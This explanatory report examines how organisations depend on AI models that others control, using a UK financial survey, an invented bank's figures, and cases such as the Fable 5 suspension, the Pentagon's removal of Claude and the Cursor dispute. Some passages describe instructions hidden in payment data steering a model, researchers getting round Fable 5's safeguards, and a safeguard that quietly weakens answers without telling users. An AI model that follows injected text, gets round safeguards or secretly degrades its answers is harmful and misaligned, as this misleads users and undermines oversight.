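# How organisations rely on AI models they do not control

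## What it means to rely on a model that someone else controls

Most organisations that use capable AI models buy access from a company that owns and runs them. On 17 June, for example, the London bank HSBC (2026) announced a multi-year partnership with Google Cloud under which it will build tools on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Tackling financial crime is among the first uses. HSBC monitors nearly a billion transactions a month for signs of it, and expects the new tools to let it step in twice as fast once it detects a risk. Its chief executive, Georges Elhedery, said that human judgement and accountability would stay at the core.

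Suppose HSBC's Gemini-based tools work well at first, but then Gemini starts to treat a certain kind of payment as harmless. HSBC's engineers might have reworded the instructions they send with each payment, or Google might have moved the bank to a newer version of the model or adjusted a filter. To restore the earlier behaviour, HSBC could undo its own change, but it would have to ask Google to undo the others. How much that matters depends on which tasks the bank has given the model and how well it could manage without it.

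HSBC is one of many UK financial firms that rely on AI from third parties. On 26 October British regulators published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Among systems that firms rated as high in materiality (roughly, those most important to the business), the share rose from 35% to 53% in two years. The size of that increase is less certain than it looks because, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out, the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed after 2024, and most of the detailed findings rest on 105 of the 196 firms. The survey also covers machine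 learning generally, so its third-party figures include more than the kind of models discussed here.

### The basic terms

Here, a model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers learned in training, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. The provider is the company that runs the model and sells or grants access to it. Hosted access means using a model that runs on the provider's computers or on a cloud company's. This is the usual way to use Gemini. The customer sends text over a network and gets text back, but never holds the weights.

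An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights so that others can run it, as Meta did with Llama and Alibaba with Qwen. An organisation that runs a model on computers it controls is self-hosting. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages, whereas an ordinary chatbot only replies.

An outside model is one whose access, behaviour or updates someone other than the user controls. An organisation can control some of these but not others, and the model is still an outside model if someone else controls any one of them.

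### The layers of control

A developer that hosts its own model can watch how customers use it, cap their usage, cut them off, alter the safeguards or retire the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and points out that the developer loses all of them over any copy of the weights that somebody has downloaded. The paper treats this as a danger because a criminal may have the copy, but it also protects a bank that wants its tools to keep working. Customers with hosted access lack this protection, and their access does sometimes stop, as with the suspension of Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

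An organisation can download an open-weight model and run it on rented machines, but it then still depends on the machines' owner. Few companies rent out such machines. In the UK survey, the three largest cloud and compute companies accounted for 79% of reported provider relationships, and the three largest sellers of model access for 54%, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). British oversight has so far focused on the companies that supply computing. The Treasury has designated four suppliers as "critical third parties", whose resilience the financial regulators then oversee. Wraight identifies them as arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell two of the best-known model families, are not on the list.

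Training, in which the customer takes no part, fixes much of what a model tends to do. Firms seem well aware of this, as 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for the systems they had built. An organisation that hosts a model itself can adjust it by fine-tuning, or training it further on the organisation's own data. Rebuilding the model is much harder. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) gives examples, such as changing the mixture of training data or the architecture, that require materials the original developer may never have released.

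A trained model can be given further instructions on how to behave through a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's own and often hidden from the user. Customers who build directly on a hosted model can write the system prompt themselves, while those who buy a finished assistant usually get the vendor's. Either way, it gives incomplete control. The model takes in the system prompt, the question and any attached document as one run of text, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as the reason instructions hidden in a document can work. A fraudster who can write in the reference field of a payment may therefore have a little control over a model that reads it.

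Hosted access differs most from software that a company runs itself in how updates are handled. Kostakis Bouzoukas, writing on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, explains that under the older arrangement the company chooses when a change goes live, decides which tests it must pass, and can roll it back. When a supplier changes its model, the company may see only the effect. Even Apple has taken on some of this dependence through an agreement, announced in January 2026, to base its next models on Google's.

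The model name a customer types in may not refer to one fixed thing. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes what can lie behind a name at OpenAI: an alias that the company maps to a particular snapshot of the model, a router that chooses among submodels according to the request, safety filters, rules about tools, and eventually a shutdown. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of this AI forum discussed in February how little control firms may have over vendors' changes, which often come at short notice.

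When an organisation hosts its own copy of a model, that copy changes only when its staff change it, but nobody has promised the organisation a next version. The developer may keep future releases proprietary or attach tighter terms to them. An organisation whose plans depend on downloading new versions would then have reached what *Project Greenhouse* calls a "dead end".

Both kinds of customer are also bound by terms of use. A customer with hosted access controls its own data mainly through the contract, which has clauses on whether the provider may train on the data and how long it may store them. Among the UK respondents, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts for highly material third-party systems. Many open-weight licences let a firm run the model commercially, without a fee, wherever it likes. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) records exceptions, including a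 Llama licence with extra requirements for firms that have more than 700 million monthly users. Those requirements will affect few banks, but bans on particular uses could affect more.

The last party that may have control over the model is the state with jurisdiction over the provider. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the US government's threat to use the Defense Production Act against a vendor of AI models, and interprets that law as letting the state commandeer private infrastructure once it becomes essential to defence. The vendor might have very little say in such a dispute, and a foreign customer would have less.

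Self-hosting a model reduces a state's control over its use but does not end it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) distinguishes depending on a service that foreigners operate from possessing weights that a country can run under its own control. It finds the same distinction in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a joint statement published on 24 July 2026, while Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Such limits would weaken the protection that possession gives. If the United States told its own firms and its allies which foreign weights they may use, a country that kept a Chinese model as insurance against losing American ones could find that American rules governed both.

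HSBC controls different layers of AI in different parts of its business. In December 2025 it agreed to use the commercial models of Mistral AI, a French developer, and to run them on its own internal systems, so the bank controls the computers and the running copy. Mistral trained the models and will train the future ones that the deal also covers, and it is subject to French and European Union law. The two companies did not state in their announcement whether the bank may keep the models if the partnership ends, which is the term that would matter most in that event. A single bank can therefore depend heavily on a supplier for one task and have much more control for another, so it makes sense to ask about control use by use.

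### An invented bank

A small example with round figures makes it easier to compare the possible arrangements in numbers. The bank in the example and its figures are invented.

Each day the bank's systems flag 10,000 payments as possibly criminal, and an outside model sorts them by how suspicious they look. The bank employs 50 investigators. Each works 480 minutes a day, and a full check of one payment takes 12 minutes, so together they can do

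50 × 480 ÷ 12 = 2,000 full checks a day.

The bank's 50 investigators can properly check one flagged payment in five. Checking all 10,000 properly would take 250 investigators. If the 50 tried to check every payment, they would have 2.4 minutes for each.

The invented bank's predicament is realistic. In an account published by Google Cloud, HSBC says that under its older method, fixed rules flagged transactions, many of them innocent, and investigators checked them by hand. HSBC then developed a screening system with Google. HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* reports that the system finds two to four times more financial crime with 60% fewer false positives. These figures call for some caution, because HSBC helped build the system and Google now sells it to others. If they are right, and nearly all of the invented bank's 10,000 flags were false alarms, a 60% cut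 would still leave roughly 4,000, twice what its staff can check.

### Loss and authority

People arguing about a bank like this tend to confuse how much it would lose if the model disappeared with how much the model is allowed to do without a person's agreement.

Say that the model only puts the payments in order, and investigators decide every case they open. The model can neither block nor release anything. Take it away, though, and the investigators still have time for 2,000 payments but no longer know which 2,000. A random pick would contain about a fifth of the criminal payments in the pile. The bank depends heavily on a model that only advises. (Whether a model that settles which 8,000 payments nobody opens is still only advising is a fair question, and the section on advisory use takes it up.)

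In a different arrangement, the bank lets the model block or release small payments without approval, but it also keeps a second model from another provider, which its staff test every week on the same payments. The bank could therefore replace the first model tomorrow. Lock-in would prevent this, because leaving a supplier would then cost so much that the bank would stay even though it would rather leave.

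Five stances recur in debates about outside models. Three mostly concern the risk of losing the model. Uncritical dependence means relying on an outside model without checking its output, limiting its role or preparing for its loss. Safeguarded dependence means relying on one with tested alternatives, contract terms and an exit plan in place. Isolation means refusing outside models, or admitting only those that the organisation runs itself. The other two stances concern who has the authority to decide. In advisory use, the model recommends and a person who can refuse decides. Under delegated authority, the model is permitted to decide or act without prior human approval of each case.

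| Stance | Loss if the outside model went away | Authority of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical dependence | High, and probably unmeasured | Whatever staff let it have |
| Safeguarded dependence | Limited by the alternatives, if they work | Low or high |
| Isolation | None directly; the organisation forgoes the benefit instead | Low or high, for a model it runs itself |
| Advisory use | Low or high | Low, at least on paper |
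| Delegated authority | Low or high | High |

A firm usually has one position on who hosts its models and another on how many decisions to leave to them, and criticism of one position may not apply to the other. For example, an organisation that bans externally hosted models may still leave every decision to a model it hosts itself.

British financial firms mostly report that they depend heavily on outside providers but delegate little to AI agents. Of those that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mainly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2%, or about two of the 105 firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. Lewis Silkin reports that firms classed many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult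 to replace, and that only a minority had tested exit plans.

Most of the evidence on dependence is about cloud services, and a model may be easier to replace than the cloud service it runs on. The figures on autonomy are the firms' own descriptions of formal authority, the right to decide. Whoever holds that right may not have real authority, the actual control over what gets decided.

### Misuse and disuse

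Researchers were studying both too much and too little reliance on machines well before language models existed. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished several ways people deal with automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads operators to stop monitoring properly or biases their decisions. One such bias is now called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. In a well-known example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system for a day or more, until the ship ran aground.

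Disuse is neglect or under-use, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers. Parasuraman and Riley say false alarms are a common cause, often because designers forget how rare the event they want to detect is. Suppose 10 in 100,000 payments are criminal, and an alarm catches all ten but also goes off for 1% of the honest ones. It will go off about 1,010 times, and only ten of those will be for criminal payments. Staff who get a hundred false alarms for every real one learn to ignore the alarm.

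Uncritical dependence is misuse by a whole organisation. Isolation can be disuse, if a firm turns down a model that would have helped because an earlier one wasted its time. But it need not be disuse if the firm thinks the model excellent and refuses it because a foreign company could switch it off. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without considering how this affects the people around it, so that the operator is left with whatever work the machine doesn't do. An example is a manager who buys a sorting model for the invented bank and never asks what 50 investigators can usefully do with its output. Abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse.

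"Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse" defines use as the voluntary switching on or off of automation by its human operators. This definition doesn't fully cover hosted models, because the provider can switch them off too. A pilot can disengage the autopilot, but nobody expects the manufacturer to do so in mid-flight. An organisation that trusts a hosted model exactly as much as its record deserves can still suddenly lose access to it.

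## Uncritical dependence and the loss of access

Two companies might send every customer email through the same outside model. The first knows which of its systems call the model and has tested a rival on last month's emails. Both use the model heavily, but only the second company's dependence is uncritical, because it has never considered what it would do without the model. The difference doesn't show while the model is available, since both companies get the same answers at the same price. If they lost access, the first might spend a difficult afternoon switching over, while the second would discover how dependent it was as its customers began to notice the failure.

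The number of unprepared companies is hard to estimate. In a poll of 500 American executives by Zapier, which sells automation software, 47% said their company could not run properly if its main AI supplier withdrew tomorrow, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). About 27% said their company relied on AI vendors for nearly all of its operations. The 47% figure is based on guesses about a hypothetical event, and the executives who gave that answer had at least noticed the dependence. The British finding that only a minority of financial firms had tested their exit plans is more useful because it concerns what firms had done.

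### How lock-in builds up

Companies usually become locked in to a model without deciding to, through work that makes it more useful to them. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) lists where this work accumulates in software development: prompts, project rules, tools, tests, memory and agent workflows. The invented bank, which has a model sort 10,000 flagged payments a day, would have most of these.

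The prompt, the instructions sent to the model with each payment, might start at half a page. Whenever the model misjudges some kind of payment, a member of staff adds a sentence to correct it. After a year there may be sixty of these sentences, many of them written to correct one model's quirks. Another model might not share those quirks, and might take some of the corrections too far.

The bank's tests can also favour the model it already has. Staff might test a rival on old payments by comparing its ranking with what investigators decided at the time. But the investigators opened only payments that the old model had ranked highly, so the bank has no verdict on the rest. If the rival was better at spotting a kind of crime that the old model ranked low, the test would not show it.

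The software that connects a model to a customer's other systems may also need rework, even when the customer stays with the same provider. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 on 11 December 2026. Most programs need only a new model name, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), but some will need more changes. Two of the replacements do not support one of the old settings for how much the model reasons before it answers, and one of them can use tools only through a particular interface. Fine-tuned versions stop working on the same day as the model they came from, so a customer that trained one on its own data has to find another way to get the same behaviour.

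Compared with all this work, the price of the model may hardly matter. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs $1 per million tokens of input, up from $0.25 (a token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word). If the invented bank used GPT-5 mini and sent 2,000 tokens with each payment, it would send 20 million a day, and its daily bill for input would go from

20 × $0.25 = $5 to 20 × $1 = $20.

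The increase is about $5,500 a year. Properly testing another provider's model would probably cost more than that in staff time, so the bank would stay with its current provider and pay four times the old price.

Staff also get used to having a model, sometimes because they are ordered to use one. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that an unnamed US official refuses to see staff about a piece of work unless they have run it through AI at least once. The official wants to force them to learn, which is reasonable, but a team that works this way for several years may find it hard to stop. By then, their files may also be stored in the tool. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the automation company Avantra, told ITPro that documents, slides and projects are now kept in these tools, and he expects moving them to become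 a real problem within two years.

Manual skill is probably the hardest thing to get back. Before the invented bank had a model, its investigators had to choose which 2,000 payments to open each day, and this taught them which details gave a criminal away. Once the model does the sorting, experienced investigators stop practising this skill and new ones don't learn it. Nobody notices the loss until the model stops working and the bank needs the skill again.

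### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, and customers had access to them for three days. Fable 5 was on general sale and had strong safeguards against use in cyber attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, who used it for cyber defence.

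Anthropic received a US government directive at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June to suspend all access by foreign nationals, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

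Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, although the directive did not order it to cut off Americans. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking requests from abroad would not have been enough, because the directive also covered foreign nationals in the United States. Checking the name on the account would not have worked either, since one company's account can carry requests from staff of several nationalities, or from software acting for them.

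The government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic disputed that this justified a recall. The company, which had an interest in defending its product, said that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities in its own tests, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit. Customers had lost access regardless of who was right.

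Customers kept access to every other Anthropic model, including Opus 4.8, so anyone who had stayed on Opus 4.8 that week lost nothing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig thought the directive especially important for companies whose software automatically adopts the latest model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the firm advises such companies to check their model names, aliases and routing rules for anything that still points to a suspended model, and warns against sending the work straight to a substitute. A company may first have to check what it has promised its customers, how it must handle their data, and whether its own procedures or its regulator require it to validate the new model.

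On 26 June the government approved the first exemptions, which returned Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes these organisations as those that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for the wider group of American and foreign Glasswing partners. A London bank that had been a trusted partner on 9 June would not have regained access on 26 June.

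The government lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after the suspension (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, the nineteenth day. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer, as Anthropic promised only to restore access through them as quickly as possible.

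Fable 5 also came back with a new filter, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless requests during routine coding and debugging more often than before. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 instead, with a notice to the user, so customers who did a lot of debugging got back a slightly different service from the one they had lost.

Karstens says teams which had already assumed any model could disappear overnight "barely noticed" the suspension, while everyone else had to scramble. He gives no figures, and some teams may have barely noticed because three days is too short to write sixty corrections into a prompt or forget how to do a job by hand. The episode tested whether customers knew which model their software was calling, but it provides little evidence of what happens when an organisation loses a model it has used for two years.

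*Sovereign by necessity?* points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access and had no contractual remedy, which shows how little a contract can do when a state intervenes. Switching to another American provider might not have protected them either. OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time, to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

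### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US Department of Defense had much longer to grow dependent on a model. The American government and military had used Anthropic's tools since 2024, and by February 2026 the company's Claude models were the only AI models in the military's classified systems, according to Mint's *Pentagon taps Boeing, Lockheed Martin in first step to blacklist Anthropic*.

Much of that use went through the Maven Smart System, a platform that the software company Palantir runs for the Pentagon. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish summary of BBC reporting, analysts use Maven to go through satellite images and drone footage, and the data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors.

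The dispute was about who should decide what Claude could do. The Pentagon wanted it for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defence officials replied that they could not run operations if they had to seek a supplier's approval for particular uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, later objected to the model itself. *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*, in The Hans India, reports that he told CNBC the company had "a different policy preference that is baked into the model". Whoever trains a model can build in limits that outside customers, including militaries, cannot remove alone.

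On Tuesday 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5:01pm on Friday to change the company's policies. If Anthropic refused, the administration might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply, or declare it a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for companies with ties to hostile states. The Pentagon also asked the contractors Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Claude. A senior official was already predicting that it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle".

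Anthropic did not give way, and on 27 February Hegseth ordered the department to stop using its products within six months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. In March Michael conceded that Claude was "not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop".

Claude was still in use when the deadline passed at the end of August. On 10 September Michael said that the move was about 90% complete, that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence gathering in the last days before it completed the move, and that Claude had supported operations against Iran. One said that Pentagon staff had used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos models, throughout the dispute. On 5 October the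 department confirmed that it had stopped using Claude. The removal had taken a little over seven months.

The courts had limited effect on access. Anthropic brought two cases because the government had applied the supply chain risk label under two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company on broader federal restrictions that arose from the dispute. In early September Michael wrote on X that the label still applied (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while the California ruling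 also stands, as MeriTalk explains. Anthropic can ask the full appeals court or the Supreme Court to review the case. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon will by then have spent months working with other models.

#### Was the removal hard?

Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst and former defence official, told the BBC that the late finish showed that organisations can't simply plug in such systems and run them. She said the systems may be difficult to remove once an organisation has integrated them. The Pentagon missed its deadline even though it had some of the world's largest AI companies on contract to supply replacements, which supports her view.

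Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, gave a more positive account on CBS. According to Clubic, a French technology site, he said the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, without hampering operations. Michael went further, telling reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better". Both men had reasons to say so, as Michael was defending his department's decision and Sankar says the freedom to swap models drives Palantir's commercial growth. Neither gave measurements of how well the work went before and after the change.

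These views can be reconciled. Maven is a single platform run by a contractor that could change the model behind it, and it seems to have switched early, while other uses of Claude in the department took longer to replace. Removing Claude was hard for the Pentagon, but operations had little reason to suffer because the old model kept running while the new ones were brought in.

If Anthropic had been able to switch Claude off on 27 February, the day before a war began, the result might have been very different. Sankar says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming each planner worked ten eight-hour days, that is a drop from 4,000 hours of work to four. The figure comes from a vendor and covers more than Claude, but if it is roughly right, the department could not have gone back to planning by hand at the same pace.

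Michael has since said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". He worried that the supplier might fall behind its rivals. That is a reasonable worry, though in this case its model was good enough that people were reportedly still using it a month after the deadline.

### Windsurf and Cursor

Commercial rivalry can also end access. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude that it gave Windsurf, a coding-tool company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that the company got less than five days' notice. Windsurf could still use other developers' models, and its users could connect to Claude through their own Anthropic accounts.

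Cursor, a larger coding tool, faced a similar threat to its access this year. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company in August, and on 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says that the company could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, given how Elon Musk's other companies had behaved. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days, but said it would not supply any new models during that period.

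Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell wrote that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", according to *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (The Indian Express, 2026). He also said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Cursor's whole product depends on AI models, but it could have carried on without this supplier.

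A programmer who insisted on OpenAI's models would have had more trouble. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that users could pay OpenAI directly and enter their own access key, but the key would not work with autocomplete, background agents and several other features. They could also install OpenAI's coding assistant inside Cursor.

In the end nobody had to, because OpenAI extended access past 12 November. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (Grok Build is Cursor's new name). The agreement has stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, and it adds the newer GPT-6 family.

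### The four cases compared

| Case | Who ended access | Notice | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic, to comply with a US directive | None | Opus 4.8 and other providers' models |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | The customer's own leadership | Six months, overrun by about one | OpenAI, Google, xAI and open-weight models |
| Claude in Windsurf, 2025 | Anthropic | Less than five days, by Windsurf's account | Other models, or users' own Anthropic accounts |
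| OpenAI's models in Cursor, 2026 | OpenAI, which then changed its mind | 76 days, later extended | Other models, which already carried about 95% of traffic |

These customers all lost access to a model for reasons unrelated to how well it worked. Amazon's researchers and the Commerce Department set off the June suspension, a dispute over permitted uses ended the Pentagon's use of Claude, and the coding tools lost access because of who was buying them. An organisation could have judged its model's quality perfectly and still not have foreseen the cut-off.

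An organisation that followed the news might have anticipated some of these losses of access. SpaceX announced its plan to buy Cursor in June, more than two months before OpenAI acted, and people were already worrying that model suppliers would leave. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was public before Hegseth gave his order. The June directive is the exception, and it also gave customers the least time to respond.

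Advance notice helps a customer most when it can keep using the old model while it prepares the new one. The Pentagon could do this and still needed seven months. Cursor would have had eleven weeks, which was probably ample time to replace a supplier that handled a twentieth of its traffic, but would be tight for an organisation in the Pentagon's position.

### The bank without its model

Each of the four customers had some other model to turn to. The invented bank's worst case is that its model vanishes for 18 days and nothing replaces it. Every day its systems still flag 10,000 payments, and its 50 investigators can still check 2,000 of them. The backlog after 18 days is

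(10,000 − 2,000) × 18 = 8,000 × 18 = 144,000 payments.

Investigators also left 8,000 payments a day unopened while the model was working, but the bank had a reason to leave them because the model had ranked them as the least suspicious. Without a ranking, the bank has no grounds for treating any particular payment as safe, so all 8,000 have to wait.

Clearing 144,000 payments by hand would take the investigators 72 days, even if no new ones arrived. The bank would have to hold the payments or release them. Holding them would delay rent or wages for a great many innocent customers. Releasing them would probably let through about four-fifths of the criminal payments, because investigators without a ranking can only choose which payments to check at random.

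The length of the gap affects the backlog more than anything else in this calculation. If a replacement were working after three days, the backlog would be 24,000. If the bank took as long as the Pentagon to change models, about 210 days, and had no model in the meantime, the backlog would be 1.68 million. To cover the gap with people, the bank would have to hire 200 more investigators, four times the present staff.

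The bank would still have a backlog when the model returned. The model could sort the 144,000 payments again, but if the bank opened the usual top fifth, investigators would have 28,800 extra checks while new payments filled their normal hours. Ten borrowed investigators, each doing 40 checks a day, would need another 72 days to finish them. If the model came back with altered filters, as Fable 5 did, the bank would also have to test it before relying on its ranking of old or new payments.

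## Uncritical dependence and changes in the model's behaviour

A model can answer every request on time and still get worse at the job it was bought for. Suppose that 100 of the invented bank's 10,000 flagged payments each day are criminal, and that the model usually ranks 90 of these among the 2,000 that investigators open. Then the model's behaviour changes, and it ranks only 80 of them that high. If criminal payments arrive at random, the number investigators find would vary by nine or ten a day anyway, so the bank would need a week or two to be confident the fall was real. Even then, it wouldn't know whether the model had got worse or the criminals had moved to another bank, because any criminal payments the model missed would be among the 8,000 that nobody opens.

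The provider might have made a mistake, or it might have changed the service deliberately for reasons unrelated to this customer. The provider, a government with power over it, or an intruder who tampered with the model's training might also have secretly steered the model. The bank would see the same ten missing payments in every case. But a provider will usually fix a mistake once it knows about it, while a deliberate change lasts until the provider decides to reverse it.

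### Faults in the service

On 5 August 2025 Anthropic began mistakenly sending some requests for its model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, two days later. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

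At the invented bank, 0.8% would be 80 payments a day. But the harm was uneven, because a user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. The share of misrouted requests also depended on where customers bought the model. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so two companies using the same model could have disagreed about whether anything was wrong.

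Anthropic introduced two more faults in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, which was easy to spot. The other affected how the model chose its next word. The software first picks out the most probable candidates, but the approximation it used to save time sometimes dropped the best one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next.

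Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had found the causes, according to *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident. The detailed figures followed on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began. A customer who had noticed a problem in August would have had little information about it except other people's complaints.

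A second run of complaints, in spring 2026, had more varied causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes but doesn't give the share of traffic affected, so nobody outside the company can compare the scale of the problem with the year before.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long waits made the program look frozen to some users. It told users about the change in the program and let them switch back. Most kept the new default, but many complained that Claude seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it tried to save money and time by clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Until 10 April, a bug made the software clear the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude would carry on with a task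 while losing the record of why it had started. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of internal tests. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it.

The bug was an accident, but Anthropic made the other two changes deliberately and later regretted them. A customer might still have preferred the faster default. All three changes affected Claude Code and related products, but not customers who called the model directly and wrote their own system prompts.

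### Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic wrote in that April account that it never intentionally degrades its models. Seven weeks later it released Fable 5 with safeguards designed to give weaker answers to some requests, because the underlying model was good enough at hacking and biology to help people do great damage.

The safeguards rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), lists the subjects they cover as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier detects one of these, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and admitted it had set the classifiers cautiously enough to catch harmless requests.

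The average is a poor guide to how often any one customer would see the notice. A law firm might never see it, whereas a drug company would see it constantly, because Anthropic had arranged for most questions about biology and chemistry to go to Opus 4.8. Even the invented bank might have a few payments to laboratory suppliers sorted by a different model from the rest. The bank would get a notice when this happened, but the notice would help only if the bank's software kept it and someone read it.

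Fable 5 also had a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic left out of the launch post but described in the system card, a technical document of more than 300 pages. The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) preserves the original wording. When someone asked for help developing frontier language models, such as designing the computing systems that train them, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would limit the answer's usefulness without telling the user. Anthropic might alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or apply a small amount of extra training. It estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

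Anthropic said it acted because its model could speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but it worried most about people who would ignore them. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that critics suspected Anthropic also wanted to avoid helping competitors. Both motives would lead to the same safeguard, so its existence doesn't show whether the critics were right.

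There was also an argument for secrecy. Attackers often get past a safeguard by trying thousands of prompts and keeping those that don't trigger a warning, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* concedes that this is much harder if there's no warning. But without a warning, honest researchers who get a poor answer can't tell whether the problem was hard, the model was confused or the safeguard had wrongly identified their work as frontier development, so they can't report false alarms.

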